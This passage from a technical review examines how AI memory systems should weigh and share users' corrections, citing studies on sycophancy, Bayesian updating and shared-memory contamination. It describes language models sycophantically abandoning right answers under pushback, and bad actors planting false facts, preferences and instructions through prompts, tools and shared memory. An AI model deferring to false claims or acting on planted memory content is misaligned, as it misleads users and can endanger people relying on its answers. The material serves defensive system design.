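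For a language model, it is also unclear what the record should contain. A designer can log every sentence in the model's input when it produced an answer, but *MemShift* (2026) points out that a record of what a system read only approximates what a result depends on. The model may have ignored some of those sentences. Asking it to name the ones it used is no more reliable, because models often fail to mention hints that changed their answers.

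Logging too much is probably the better option. In the Tether experiments, removing 5%, 10% or 20% of the links led the agent to publish 5.8%, 10.5% or 21.2% of the unsafe items, while adding false links only led to extra checks. For a correctable question-answering system, an extra check would mean re-asking an old question without the withdrawn correction, which does little harm compared with leaving a dangerous answer in place.

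## Deciding whether to accept what a user says

BeliefBank's solver accepts or refuses a user's claim according to the claim's weight, but it cannot determine what that weight should be. If the designer sets the weight too low, the system will refuse true corrections, such as the parent's statement that honey can carry botulism spores, and if too high, it will accept false ones, such as the company's statement that pasteurised honey is safe from birth.

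Changing the weight makes one error rarer but the other more common. The parent's and the company's statements look about equally plausible, so a threshold that accepts the parent's will usually accept the company's too. To make both errors rarer, the system needs information that separates true corrections from false ones, such as published feeding guidance it can look up.

### How far one objection should move the system

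Suppose the system is 95% sure of a premise and a user disputes it. The chance that the premise is false now depends on how often users dispute false premises and how often they dispute true ones. Bayes' rule combines these in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{false}\mid\text{dispute})}{P(\text{true}\mid\text{dispute})} = \frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})} \times \frac{P(\text{dispute}\mid\text{false})}{P(\text{dispute}\mid\text{true})}$$

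If a premise has a 5% chance of being false, the odds that it is false are 1 to 19 before a user disputes it. If users dispute 60% of false premises and 3% of true ones, a dispute multiplies those odds by 20, making them 20 to 19. One objection from an ordinary user therefore raises the probability that the premise is false from 5% to about 51%.

Now suppose bad actors raise the share of true premises that users dispute from 3% to 15%. The multiplier falls to 4, the odds become 4 to 19, and the probability that a disputed premise is false is only about 17%. Of 1,000 premises, 50 are false, and users dispute 30 of those in both cases. But the number of true premises they dispute rises from about 29 to about 143. Honest users are as reliable as before, but their corrections are now mixed in with many more false ones.

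Whether 51% is enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a false correction does nine times as much harm as refusing a true one, the system should wait until it is 90% sure, or odds of 9 to 1. Starting from odds of 20 to 19, it needs further evidence that is about nine times as likely to appear if the user is right as if the user is wrong. When the bad actors are included, the evidence has to be about 43 times as likely.

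The same numbers can give the dispute a weight in a solver like ConCoRD's, which adds log odds. A belief held at 95% has weight ln 19, or about 2.9. The dispute has weight ln 20, or about 3.0, without the bad actors and ln 4, or about 1.4, with them. If no other beliefs are involved, the solver narrowly accepts the dispute without the bad actors and rejects it with them.

The rates here are invented, and a designer would have to estimate them by checking a sample of real disputes. They will also differ between subjects. The rule also assumes that users dispute a false premise equally often however confident the model is in it. This is doubtful, since a model may be confident in a false premise precisely because many people believe it. If users disputed only 20% of such premises, the result would be 26% instead of 51%. Even when a user correctly disputes a premise, their replacement may also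 be false, so the system has to judge it separately.

The model's 95% may be the least reliable of these numbers. If the premises it scores at 95% are true only 85% of the time, the dispute raises the chance of an error to 78%. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared several measures of confidence on about 200 trivia questions, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The confidence the model stated in words averaged about 28%, although 59% of its answers were right. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, stated confidence was higher for the right one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 85% for P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true.

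P(True) did about as well after a user had argued for a wrong answer as before, while a measure based on the probability the model assigned to its own wording fell from 85% to 63%. Entailer's belief scores resemble P(True), so they may hold up too, but these figures come from one small model. Recording the model's confidence before the user objects would be a sensible precaution.

An ordinary program should also do the multiplication. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models roughly follow Bayes' rule but depart from it in predictable ways, even when the prompt tells them to follow it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared models' revised probabilities with those that Bayes' rule gives from the models' own earlier estimates. It found that extra deference to the user usually increased the error in models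 that already changed their estimates too much, but can accidentally reduce it in models that change them too little.

### How models respond to pushback

Most assistants make no such calculation. They put the user's message in the model's input and let the model respond. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model defers to a user at the expense of sound judgment. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of this fault. Many studies of sycophancy count only the right answers that a model abandons. A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on such a test, but it would be useless in a system that users are supposed to be able to correct.

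Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, measured both errors. They gave 14 open-weight models about 42,600 factual questions, each with and without a user's opinion, worded in 21 ways. A wrong opinion overturned 19.5% of right answers, and a correct one fixed only 52.8% of wrong answers.

If these rates held for the 1,000 premises above, ordinary users would repair about 16 and spoil about 6. With the bad actors, they would still repair 16 but spoil about 28. A premise the model is 95% sure of is probably harder to overturn than an average trivia answer, so the real numbers of repaired and spoiled premises should both be lower. But the same model could plausibly gain from one group of users and lose from another.

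A user may also object without offering an alternative. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had small models answer multiple-choice questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Tran tried a similar challenge on trivia questions without answer options, and also tried stating a right or wrong answer.

| Model and pushback | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
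|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, "Are you sure?", reply of up to 96 tokens (Lee) | 13.0% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, "Are you sure?", reply of up to 1,024 tokens (Lee) | 12.6% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, challenge with no alternative (Tran) | 60% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, user states an answer (Tran) | 65% if the stated answer is wrong | 70% if it is right |

When given room to reason, Qwen3-8B corrected twice as many errors without abandoning more right answers. Tran's model did much worse when the user challenged its answer without supplying another, probably because trivia is hard to work out by reasoning and an open question offers no short list of alternatives. Tran concludes that the answer the user supplies accounts for nearly all of the correction.

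Lee also worked out when indiscriminate pushback helps. If a model's accuracy is *a*, and pushback makes it correct a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandon a share *k* of its right ones, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

Pushback helps only when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-8B with long replies, that limit is about 77%. The model's accuracy was 70.5%, so it gained 3.8 percentage points. The more accurate the premises already are, the more selective the system must be about giving them up. If they are right 95% of the time, *c* must be more than 19 times *k*, but here it was only 3.4 times as large.

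*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) examines how models arrive at a changed answer when a user pushes back on their solutions to long arithmetic problems. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. It did this mostly by recalculating. The share of its replies that contained written calculations rose from 15% without pushback to 70–91% under most polite forms of pushback. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and usually changed its answer without any visible calculation.

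This suggests that designers should have a system treat an objection first as a reason to recheck the premise, and only then as evidence against it. The recheck must not rely on the system's earlier reasoning. When Huang and Zhang put a faulty calculation in Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer, the model was less likely to give up the wrong result when a user disputed it. A system that shows its premises could likewise become less likely to correct a mistake if it rereads its old reasoning instead of looking for new evidence.

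*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of a trade-off in frontier models. Models received a claim that contradicted their answer, attributed either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy. Half the claims were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. In this test, Opus 5 was much harder to mislead, but it also ignored most good evidence. The models had to reply with a single letter, without room to check the claim, and the averages combine true and false claims.

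Prompts that told the models to resist the user also made them less responsive to trustworthy sources. Shapira and colleagues then took two small open models and set to zero 1,000 weights in each that supported deference to users. The models became less sycophantic but also accepted fewer true corrections from experts and tools. When Lee altered a small model's internal activations, the change that stopped it from abandoning right answers also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%.

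Still, the trade-off is not fixed. Seo and colleagues found that larger models resisted wrong opinions better, and in most model families they also accepted correct ones more often. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the smallest models abandoned right answers at a higher rate than they corrected wrong ones, but the two rates were about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Better models can apparently make fewer errors of both kinds, while a prompt that only makes a model less likely to change its answer usually cannot reduce both.

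### What makes a model give way

How sure a user sounds considerably affects whether a model is persuaded. Seo and colleagues found that "I am not very sure" was the least persuasive wording, whether the user's opinion was right or wrong. But a confident tone is easy to fake. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that casual assertion persuaded models 84.5% of the time and led to both good and bad changes.

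A model's certainty partly protects it from being talked out of its answers. Huang and Zhang asked each of ten frontier models the same moral questions 21 times to see how settled its answers were. A mildly worded opposing opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often where the model's answers were split than where all 21 agreed. Even on the settled questions, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 17.5 percentage points more often with pushback than without it, while Opus 5's answers did not change. In Lee's experiment, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given at least 90% probability.

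Repeating a claim also makes a model more likely to accept it, though it should not. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that several rounds of a wrong opinion swayed all three tested models more than a single round. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites several other studies with the same result. If a system multiplied the odds that a premise is false by 20 each time the user objected, two objections would raise the probability from 5% to 95%. Repeating an objection gives the system no new information, so the system should count it only once.

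The evidence on claimed expertise is mixed. In Seo and colleagues' experiments, accuracy differed by at most two points between users who called themselves experts and users who said they were not. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that appeals to authority made models yield more, whether their first answer was right or wrong. The results may differ partly because of who the authority is. Seo and colleagues found that "an expert in this area said" was among the most effective ways to get a model to accept a wrong answer. A model might therefore give little extra weight to "I am a paediatrician" but much more to "a paediatrician told me", although it can verify neither.

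Evidence should persuade a model, but models often respond to the mere appearance of evidence. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested three ways of suggesting a wrong answer. Including a mistaken justification written by a strong model cut performance by 34%, while the other two methods cut it by 11% and 7%. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues in which objections with citations were the most effective at changing models' answers.

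Shapira and colleagues found that answers from a lookup tool were particularly influential, but that for most models, a user's claim that the tool had returned an answer had nearly as much influence. A correctable system should therefore never treat a user's report of a source as the source itself.

*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that an authority's wrong claim swayed all five tested models more when it came after the question, by up to 9.9 points. TeachMe places stored sentences above the question, which may therefore be slightly safer, though true corrections would presumably lose some influence too.

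### When a correction contradicts what the model learned in training

A correction usually contradicts something the model learned in training, and older studies disagree about how well that training protects it from false corrections. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of them. In the first, from 2021, models kept their trained answer 47% of the time when researchers had swapped a name in the supplied text. In the later one, models followed well-written counter-evidence 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. It also cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions about trained knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the supplied text contained a highly plausible falsehood.

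The company's sentence about pasteurised honey is this kind of falsehood. *MillStone* (2025) summarises similar results from a dataset of 533,000 claims paired with evidence, in which reasonable-sounding conflicts confused models more than plain factual errors did. An experiment that uses obvious falsehoods will therefore make a model look safer than it is.

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested whether planted content lasts. Wang used prompts and tools to plant false facts, preferences, instructions and changes of style in 20 models. All 20 adopted some of the content, at rates from 20% to 100%. The full paper withdraws the conference abstract's general claim that planted facts which clash with training knowledge correct themselves while the other kinds of content persist. The study therefore doesn't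 establish that models will generally discard a user's false corrections on their own.

The test of persistence covered only four small models. In all ten runs, Llama-3.1-8B rejected the false claim that Lyon is the capital of France, and it was still rejecting it ten turns later. GPT-4o-mini also never adopted a false fact. Two versions of Qwen2.5-coder rejected the false fact at first but had adopted it by turn 20 in all five runs, so a check made when the user first entered the statement would have missed the change.

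Planted preferences, such as always recommending Python, persisted in every run on all four models, and planted instructions persisted wherever a model had adopted them. Wang's explanation is that a model can check a false fact against what it learned in training but has nothing to check a preference against. By the same reasoning, false facts should also persist when the model barely knows the true ones. Seo and colleagues found that models deferred to users more on questions about particular people, works of art and sports than on science or geography, even among questions of similar difficulty.

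Self-correction would both help and harm a correctable system anyway. A model that rejects every statement that conflicts with its training will reject the company's sentence, but if it learned that honey is safe, it will also reject the parent's.

### Checking a single correction

A check is useful if true corrections pass it much more often than false ones. Suppose a search finds support for 80% of true corrections and 5% of false ones. Finding support multiplies the odds that a correction is true by 16, which raises the 51% from the earlier example to 94% and the 17% to 77%. Finding no support multiplies the odds by about 0.21, which lowers the 51% to 18%. These rates are also invented. Bad actors would try to raise the 5% by choosing false claims that some website supports.

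The easiest check is to ask the user for a source that the system can read. This may also discourage people who are only guessing. But a parent who learned about botulism from a nurse may have no link, so a system that requires one will reject many true corrections. The system also has to read the source, since a made-up citation could get a correction accepted as easily as a real one.

Searching for evidence requires less work from the user. Tran gave four models one sentence from documents about each question they still got wrong after being asked to answer again. The models corrected 90 of 111 errors when the sentence contained the right answer, but only 20 of 330 when it did not. Sentences without the answer also led the models to change up to 70% of their right answers to wrong ones. Using the top-ranked sentence corrected only 22–27% of errors, because that sentence often lacked the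 answer. An irrelevant search result is therefore worse than none, as was also the case with TeachMe's memory.

Tran suggests using a sentence only if it contains the answer, but the system usually doesn't have the answer, and a version of this filter that ran without it corrected few errors. Checking a disputed premise should be somewhat easier, because the system can look for text that supports one of two specific statements over the other. But it must compare meanings, not just keywords. Wang found that a keyword check wrongly flagged 83% of the replies in which a model had rejected a false fact, because a sentence saying that the capital is not Lyon still contains "Lyon". Similarly, a page warning parents against pasteurised honey contains most of the words in the company's claim.

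The system can also ask a second model, or the same model in a new conversation, to check what the user said. Asking the model to check again in the same conversation is unreliable. In Wang's tests, doing so lowered the share of replies affected by planted content from 100% to 55% for Gemini 2.0 Flash but left it at 75% for GPT-4o-mini. The share rose from 70% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that could be chance, since each condition had only 20 runs.

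A fresh conversation worked better, reducing the number of affected replies by 20% to 79% across eight models, with a median of 36.5%. Checking against outside references left at most 10% of replies affected on seven of the eight. But Wang calls this an upper bound on how well the check works, because the references dated from before anyone had planted the content. The tests also counted only bad content that got through, so a check that rejected everything would have received a perfect score. They don't show how many true corrections the checks would have refused.

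A plausible explanation can also mislead a model that judges answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested ways to prevent this in models that judge answers involving images. Telling the judge to be conservative raised its rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and having it answer the question before judging raised rejection by 13%. The effects varied a lot between judges, and one got slightly worse with the conservative instruction.

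A careful designer would therefore have the judge answer before it sees the premise or the correction, then show it both without saying which came from the user. Telling the judge that the user won't see its reply probably isn't enough. When Shapira and colleagues told models that only a private grader would see their answers, the models followed the user's false claims about as often as before.

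If the checks don't settle whether a claim is true, the system can store it as something the user said, without marking it true or false. The entry might read, "On 3 March, this user said that pasteurised honey is safe from birth; a search found no support." The system can then mention the claim to the user without relying on it. When a question concerns a baby's safety, it should still give the warning about honey.

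However, the label may not stop the model from relying on the claim. Tran found that Qwen2.5-7B adopted the right answer about as readily from "I think it's" as from other everyday wordings. But Shapira and colleagues found that models followed an unsupported claim less often when it came from an unnamed third party than from the user, and less often when the prompt gave a low accuracy rate for the source. A note stating how reliable such claims have been might work better than "a user said", but none of these experiments tested such a note in a correction memory.

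The system should record whether it accepted a correction separately from its reply. In Lee's tests, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies to a challenge with a concession such as "You're right", yet abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often use affirmative phrasing even when they disagree. A user, or a program that looked for "you're right", could easily conclude that the system had accepted a correction when it hadn't.

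### Facts about the user, opinions and recent events

The odds are very different when the user corrects a fact about themselves. Suppose the system is 95% sure that a user is vegetarian, and the user says this is wrong. If users dispute 90% of false premises about their own diet and only 0.1% of true ones, the correction multiplies the odds of an error by 900, which raises its probability from 5% to about 98%. The system should accept the correction without asking for a source or consulting a second model.

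Accepting a fact about the user should not lead the system to believe everything else they say. The system may reasonably store "I am a pharmacist" in that user's memory and use it to decide how technical its answers should be. But the claim doesn't establish that pasteurised honey is safe, and the system should be wary if accepting it would give the user access to information or actions that it normally restricts.

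Disputed opinions often involve no agreed fact to which a system could assign odds. Asking the model whether it agrees doesn't help either. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) presented a model with both sides of various issues. On some topics, the model agreed with whichever side the user took, with average agreement of 93.2%. On hard facts, it agreed with the false side less than 6% of the time. A system could use the same test to sort corrections by asking about the claim and its opposite in separate conversations. If the model agrees with both, its agreement is not evidence for either side, and the system should store the statement as the user's view. This would suit the dispute over letting a baby cry itself to sleep.

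Recent events are harder, because the user may know something that happened after the model's training ended. The model's 95% describes what was true then. Suppose the premise names the head of a company, and 20% of companies have replaced their head since. Before the user disputes the premise, the chance that it is still true is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. A dispute with a multiplier of 20 raises the chance that it is false from 24% to 86%, and even one with a multiplier of 4 raises it to 56%.

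There is little direct evidence on how models handle such corrections. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) groups facts that change over time with facts that people dispute, because a model may have learned conflicting versions of both. A correctable system needs to separate the two kinds, since a search with dated results can settle who runs a company but not a disagreement over values.

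If the search finds nothing, the system can store the claim with its date and search again later. It should make its own estimate of how likely a fact is to have changed, because someone planting a falsehood can easily present it as news. If the company wrote that pasteurised honey is safe from birth under guidance issued last month, no model could rule that out from its training alone. But official guidance on feeding babies is public, so the system should find it before changing its answer.

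## Deciding which other users a correction reaches

A correction can be right for one user and wrong for another. The peanut warning suits the family with the allergic child but few others. The parent's correction about honey and botulism holds for every baby, so if it stays private, other parents will keep getting the old answer.

A designer can keep a correction private, share it with a team such as a household or a hospital ward, or share it with everyone. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that current frameworks for groups of cooperating agents mostly either share all memory, which is simple but leaks private information, or give each agent its own store, which stops useful knowledge from spreading. Sharing within a team is a compromise, and a team's members often have facts and conventions in common that outsiders don't.

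For another user, a shared correction is useful only if it is true and also applies to that person:

$$P(\text{useful}) = P(\text{true}) \times P(\text{applies to this user} \mid \text{true})$$

In an example with invented numbers, the honey correction scores 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93, and the peanut correction scores 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.02. Searching for evidence or consulting a second model improves only the first factor.

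Sharing a correction with more users does not by itself call for a higher standard of proof, because it multiplies the benefit of a true correction as well as the harm of a false one. But as the audience becomes more varied, the correction tends to be less likely to fit any given recipient, and a wider reach gives attackers more to gain from planting a falsehood. Recipients are also less likely than the user who made the correction to notice that it doesn't fit, since they may not know it exists.

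### Contamination without an attacker

A team memory can be unsafe even when every member is honest and competent. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *No Attacker Needed* that ordinary, correct statements from one user often spoiled another user's answers.

In their main example, a user asks a hospital's agent to count the patients "last year". The agent takes this to mean the last calendar year and correctly answers 0. A second user asks the same question but specifies the past 12 months, and the agent correctly answers 2 and stores the exchange. A third user then asks the original question, meaning the calendar year. The agent applies the second user's definition and wrongly answers 2.

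The researchers distinguish three types of contamination. The agent can inherit one user's *meaning* for an ambiguous term such as "last year", a *data transformation* such as rounding costs to the nearest dollar, or a *procedure*. In an example of the third type, a user of the workplace chat program Slack agreed that the agent should skip messages containing links when measuring activity, because such messages are usually automated. The agent later skipped them when another user asked for a ranking by total messages.

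To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues ran each later question twice, once with the shared store as it was before the earlier user's exchange and once with that exchange added. If *S* is the original store, *S*<sup>+</sup> the store with the added entry, *R* the step that retrieves entries and *f* the agent, then the entry has contaminated the answer to question *x* if

$$f(x, R(S^{+}, x)) \text{ is worse than } f(x, R(S, x))$$

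The researchers changed nothing except adding the entry, so they could attribute any change in the agent's answers to it. This test is useful for any shared correction memory. Researchers could also use it to count the answers an entry improves, although Yang and colleagues used only later questions that the agent answered correctly without the entry.

They wrote 34 conventions by hand, each reasonable for the user who introduced it. Twenty-five concerned two databases of hospital records, MIMIC-III and eICU, and nine concerned Slack. They paired each convention with up to three later questions and ran each pair three times, using an agent built on GPT-4o. In the hospital tests, the agent wrote code to query the database and could reuse code from earlier exchanges. In the Slack tests, it was given the whole history of earlier conversations.

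Contamination affected 60% of runs on MIMIC-III, 71% on eICU and 57% on Slack. On eICU, 98% of the failures were wrong answers with no sign of an error. On MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated structure, the altered code broke more often, so 41% of failures produced no answer. Those failures are less dangerous because the user can see that something went wrong.

The researchers chose conventions that would cause errors if reused, and later questions similar enough to retrieve them, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. In the hospital tests, the memory contained only five entries, including the harmful one, and the agent retrieved four of them. The results therefore show how easily an agent misapplies a convention it finds, but not how often it would find one in a large memory. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might ask more often what "last year" means.

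### Cleaning entries before storing them

One defence is to remove users' personal conventions before they enter the shared store. Yang and colleagues had a model rewrite each exchange to keep the main request and any generally useful facts, and to remove personal definitions, formats and ways of working. If the model could not separate the two safely, it stored nothing from that exchange.

| Setting | Meaning | Data transformation | Procedure | All types |
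|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |
| eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
| Slack | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |

The table shows contamination before and after cleaning. Cleaning worked well on Slack, where the shared memory contained only conversation. In the hospital tests, the memory also contained code, and the convention often remained in the code after the model had removed it from the text.

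For example, one user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed and wanted only the size of the change. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The cleaning step removed the user's special request from the stored question but left the code unchanged. When another user asked for the change between the first and last readings, the agent reused the code and answered 26 instead of −1.

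Rounding usually appears in one identifiable place in the code, so a cleaner that also read code could probably remove it. But a procedure can affect the whole program, including which tables it joins and in what order. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest generating new code from the cleaned request instead of reusing the old code.

A memory of plain sentences, such as TeachMe's, is closer to the Slack setting, so cleaning may work better there. But cleaning can also remove essential information, such as "in children under one," which could look like a detail of one family's situation. Without that phrase, the honey correction becomes a false warning about all children. The contamination rate does not measure this loss, since a cleaner that stored nothing would score a perfect 0%.

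Storing the condition with the entry therefore seems safer than deleting it. The hospital's memory could record that the second user takes "last year" to mean the past 12 months when counting patients. The agent could then use this definition for that user and ask others what they mean.

### What users gain from sharing

The case for accepting some of this risk depends on how much sharing helps. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that learned only from their own user with agents that could also draw on other users' experience. Its system, ShareMem, shares lessons about how to do a task and which preferences to look up, but keeps the preferences themselves private. For example, an agent might learn from another user that it should check naming rules before writing code, and then look up its own user's rules.

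With four models, sharing raised the proportion of correct steps on web tasks by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points. It raised average success on personal errands, such as ordering a delivery, by 1.3 to 2.5 points. On a coding test scored out of 100, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points. These gains are modest, and access to the user's own preferences made a much larger difference on the errands and coding tests.

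The web test also favoured sharing because the user's own memory never contained experience with the website being tested. When Hu and colleagues varied this for one model, the gain from sharing was 4.1 points if the user had no experience with the site, 1.3 if they had some for about half the tasks, and −0.1 if they had some for nearly all of them. Sharing should therefore help most for new users and anyone asking about a subject on which others have already made corrections.

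Quality mattered more for shared experience than for private experience. Replacing human demonstrations with the agent's own attempts, including failed ones, lowered performance by 5.9 points with sharing and 1.5 points without it, which removed nearly all the benefit of sharing. But in a separate test in which the agents started with empty memories, the strictest filter, which accepted only near-perfect attempts, reduced the number of websites in the shared memory from 58 to 15, and performance was slightly worse than with a more moderate filter.

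A shared memory can merge similar contributions instead of storing each one separately. On the coding test, ShareMem merged similar lessons into pools of 40, 17 and 1 entries for three groups of users. A version that only added entries accumulated 462 to 493 per group and scored lower for all three. For factual corrections, merging would make it harder to see who supplied what, so the system should keep links from each merged entry to its sources.

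Sharing can also save work. In *Collaborative Memory*, Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated five users asking questions about news articles. When half of the questions overlapped, a shared memory reduced calls to outside sources by up to 61% compared with separate memories, with slightly better accuracy. The researchers chose the amount of overlap and did not include false or conflicting entries.

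None of these experiments directly measured the benefit of sharing users' factual corrections. Supplying one missing fact about honey could matter more to a parent than a gain of a few percentage points on web tasks, but many stored corrections would help only the users who made them.

### Access rules and ownership labels

A system that shares some entries needs rules for who can retrieve which ones. Rezazadeh and colleagues give each user a private memory and add a shared one. Every entry has a permanent record of who contributed it, when, which agents produced it and which sources they used. When agent *a* serves user *u* at time *t*, it can retrieve entry *m* only if

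$$\text{agents}(m) \subseteq \text{agents}(u,t) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{sources}(m) \subseteq \text{sources}(a,t)$$

An agent can retrieve an entry for a user only if the user has permission to use every agent that produced the entry and the current agent has permission to use every source the entry draws on. For example, an agent without access to a payroll database cannot retrieve an entry that draws on it. The system checks permissions each time it reads an entry, so an entry becomes unavailable to an agent as soon as that agent loses access to one of the entry's sources.

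An ordinary program should enforce these rules. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tested shared systems and found that even leading models could not reliably keep information from the wrong users. In *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (Lum and Zhang, 2026), a central program decides what each agent can see, and treats an entry as private if its sharing label is missing or malformed. In 450 trials with every entry marked private, no agent saw another's entries. Those agents all served the same user, but defaulting to private also makes sense between users, because a correction with a forgotten label then stays private instead of reaching other people.

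Deletion adds a further complication, because a group may come to depend on a correction that its author later wants deleted. *GateMem* (2026) tested whether agents that serve several people could give useful answers, respect access limits and forget information on request. It found a consistent tension among these three goals across the systems it tested.

A user may also have permission to read an entry that doesn't apply to them. Everyone on the hospital team may be allowed to see the definition of "last year" as the past 12 months, but the third user will still get a wrong answer if the agent applies it to them. To prevent this, the agent needs a record of whose definition it is.

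So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, tested how much such ownership labels help with stored passwords in a simulated set of apps. In the hardest test, they replaced the user's password for one app with another person's and varied only how the memory described it. When the memory presented the password as the user's record but named no owner, each of seven models logged in to the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs.

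Naming the owner within the sentence cut misuse from 92 runs to 1 across 305 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the stored notes named the owners. Adding a tag with the owner's name at the end of the line was much less reliable, and two models still misused the password in 28 of 35 runs. A stored correction should therefore probably read "Maria's family avoids peanuts because her son is allergic" instead of "Peanuts are unsafe" with Maria's name in a separate field.

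The label must also name the right owner. When So and colleagues wrongly named the current user as the owner, much of the misuse returned, so the name should come from the login system, not the conversation. With an accurate memory, though, each model completed three to five fewer tasks when the notes named their owners.

An agent may apply one user's preference to another because a preference, unlike a password, can look like reasonable advice for anyone. Hu and colleagues tested a version of their system that also retrieved other users' preferences, labelled by source, with instructions not to let them override the current user's. An audit by another model found that agents had misapplied someone else's preference in about 3.4% of the failed tasks in which they had seen one, and in 10.7% for one model on the coding test. Labels therefore reduce the risk, but keeping a separate store for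 each user is safer for anything that only its author needs.

### What Wikipedia can teach a shared memory

Access rules and labels determine where an entry can go, but not which private entries deserve a wider audience. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats that choice as a separate problem of selecting which candidate memories become shared and durable. Wikipedia has faced a version of this problem since 2001.

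Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately. Volunteers check recent changes for bad edits, and automated programs undo edits that look like vandalism. The site keeps earlier versions of each page, so an editor can usually restore one with a few clicks. Administrators can restrict frequently attacked pages to more established accounts, and on some pages a new user's edit stays hidden from most readers until a reviewer approves it.

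This works well for obvious vandalism, such as replacing an article with insults, but a plausible falsehood can last much longer. In 2005, a false claim linking the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations stayed in his biography for about four months. The company's sentence about pasteurised honey is closer to this kind of plausible falsehood than to obvious vandalism.

Hardly anyone reads the entries in a correction memory, which is also a disadvantage. Readers of a Wikipedia article can see a false sentence and often fix it themselves, whereas a false entry in a correction memory can affect answers without appearing on anyone's screen. Wikipedia's easy reversal is therefore worth copying, but publishing first and checking later looks unsafe for facts that could hurt someone.

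Wikipedia's editors are also supposed to settle disputes by weighing sources and arguments instead of counting votes. That gives a person with 20 accounts less of an advantage, if somebody has time to read the arguments. A system with millions of corrections would need to automate much of this review.

### Rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, automates the choice by measuring who agrees with whom. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so a large majority from one side isn't enough.

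X introduced the system as Birdwatch. *Birdwatch* (2022) describes its core algorithm, which predicts how user *u* will rate note *n*:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The number μ is the general tendency to give high ratings, and *i<sub>u</sub>* is how generous this user is compared with others. The number *f<sub>u</sub>* places the user on a single scale of viewpoints, which in practice usually matches political leaning, and *f<sub>n</sub>* does the same for the note. If the two have the same sign, the predicted rating is higher. The number *i<sub>n</sub>* is the note's helpfulness after allowing for generous raters and shared viewpoints.

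The algorithm chooses all these values together to bring its predictions close to the actual ratings, while penalizing large values. A note is published only if its *i<sub>n</sub>* is at least 0.40, its *f<sub>n</sub>* is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several other checks.

Suppose two notes each receive 20 ratings, 16 of them "helpful" and 4 "not helpful". The raters are all equally generous, with μ + *i<sub>u</sub>* = 0.2, and their viewpoints are either +0.5 or −0.5. (The ratings are invented, but the penalties are those X uses.)

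| Who rated the note helpful | Helpfulness *i<sub>n</sub>* | Viewpoint *f<sub>n</sub>* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 raters on each side | 0.41 | 0 | Passes |
| All 16 on one side, none of 4 on the other | 0.25 | 0.78 | Fails |

An ordinary vote would treat the two notes alike. The algorithm attributes much of the second note's support to the raters' viewpoint, so it gives the note little credit for that support.

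The penalty on helpfulness also makes the algorithm wait for more ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it has roughly the effect of nine extra ratings that pull the score toward zero. If *k* is the number of real ratings and *r̄* the average support left after removing generosity and viewpoint, then

$$i_n = \bar r \times \frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

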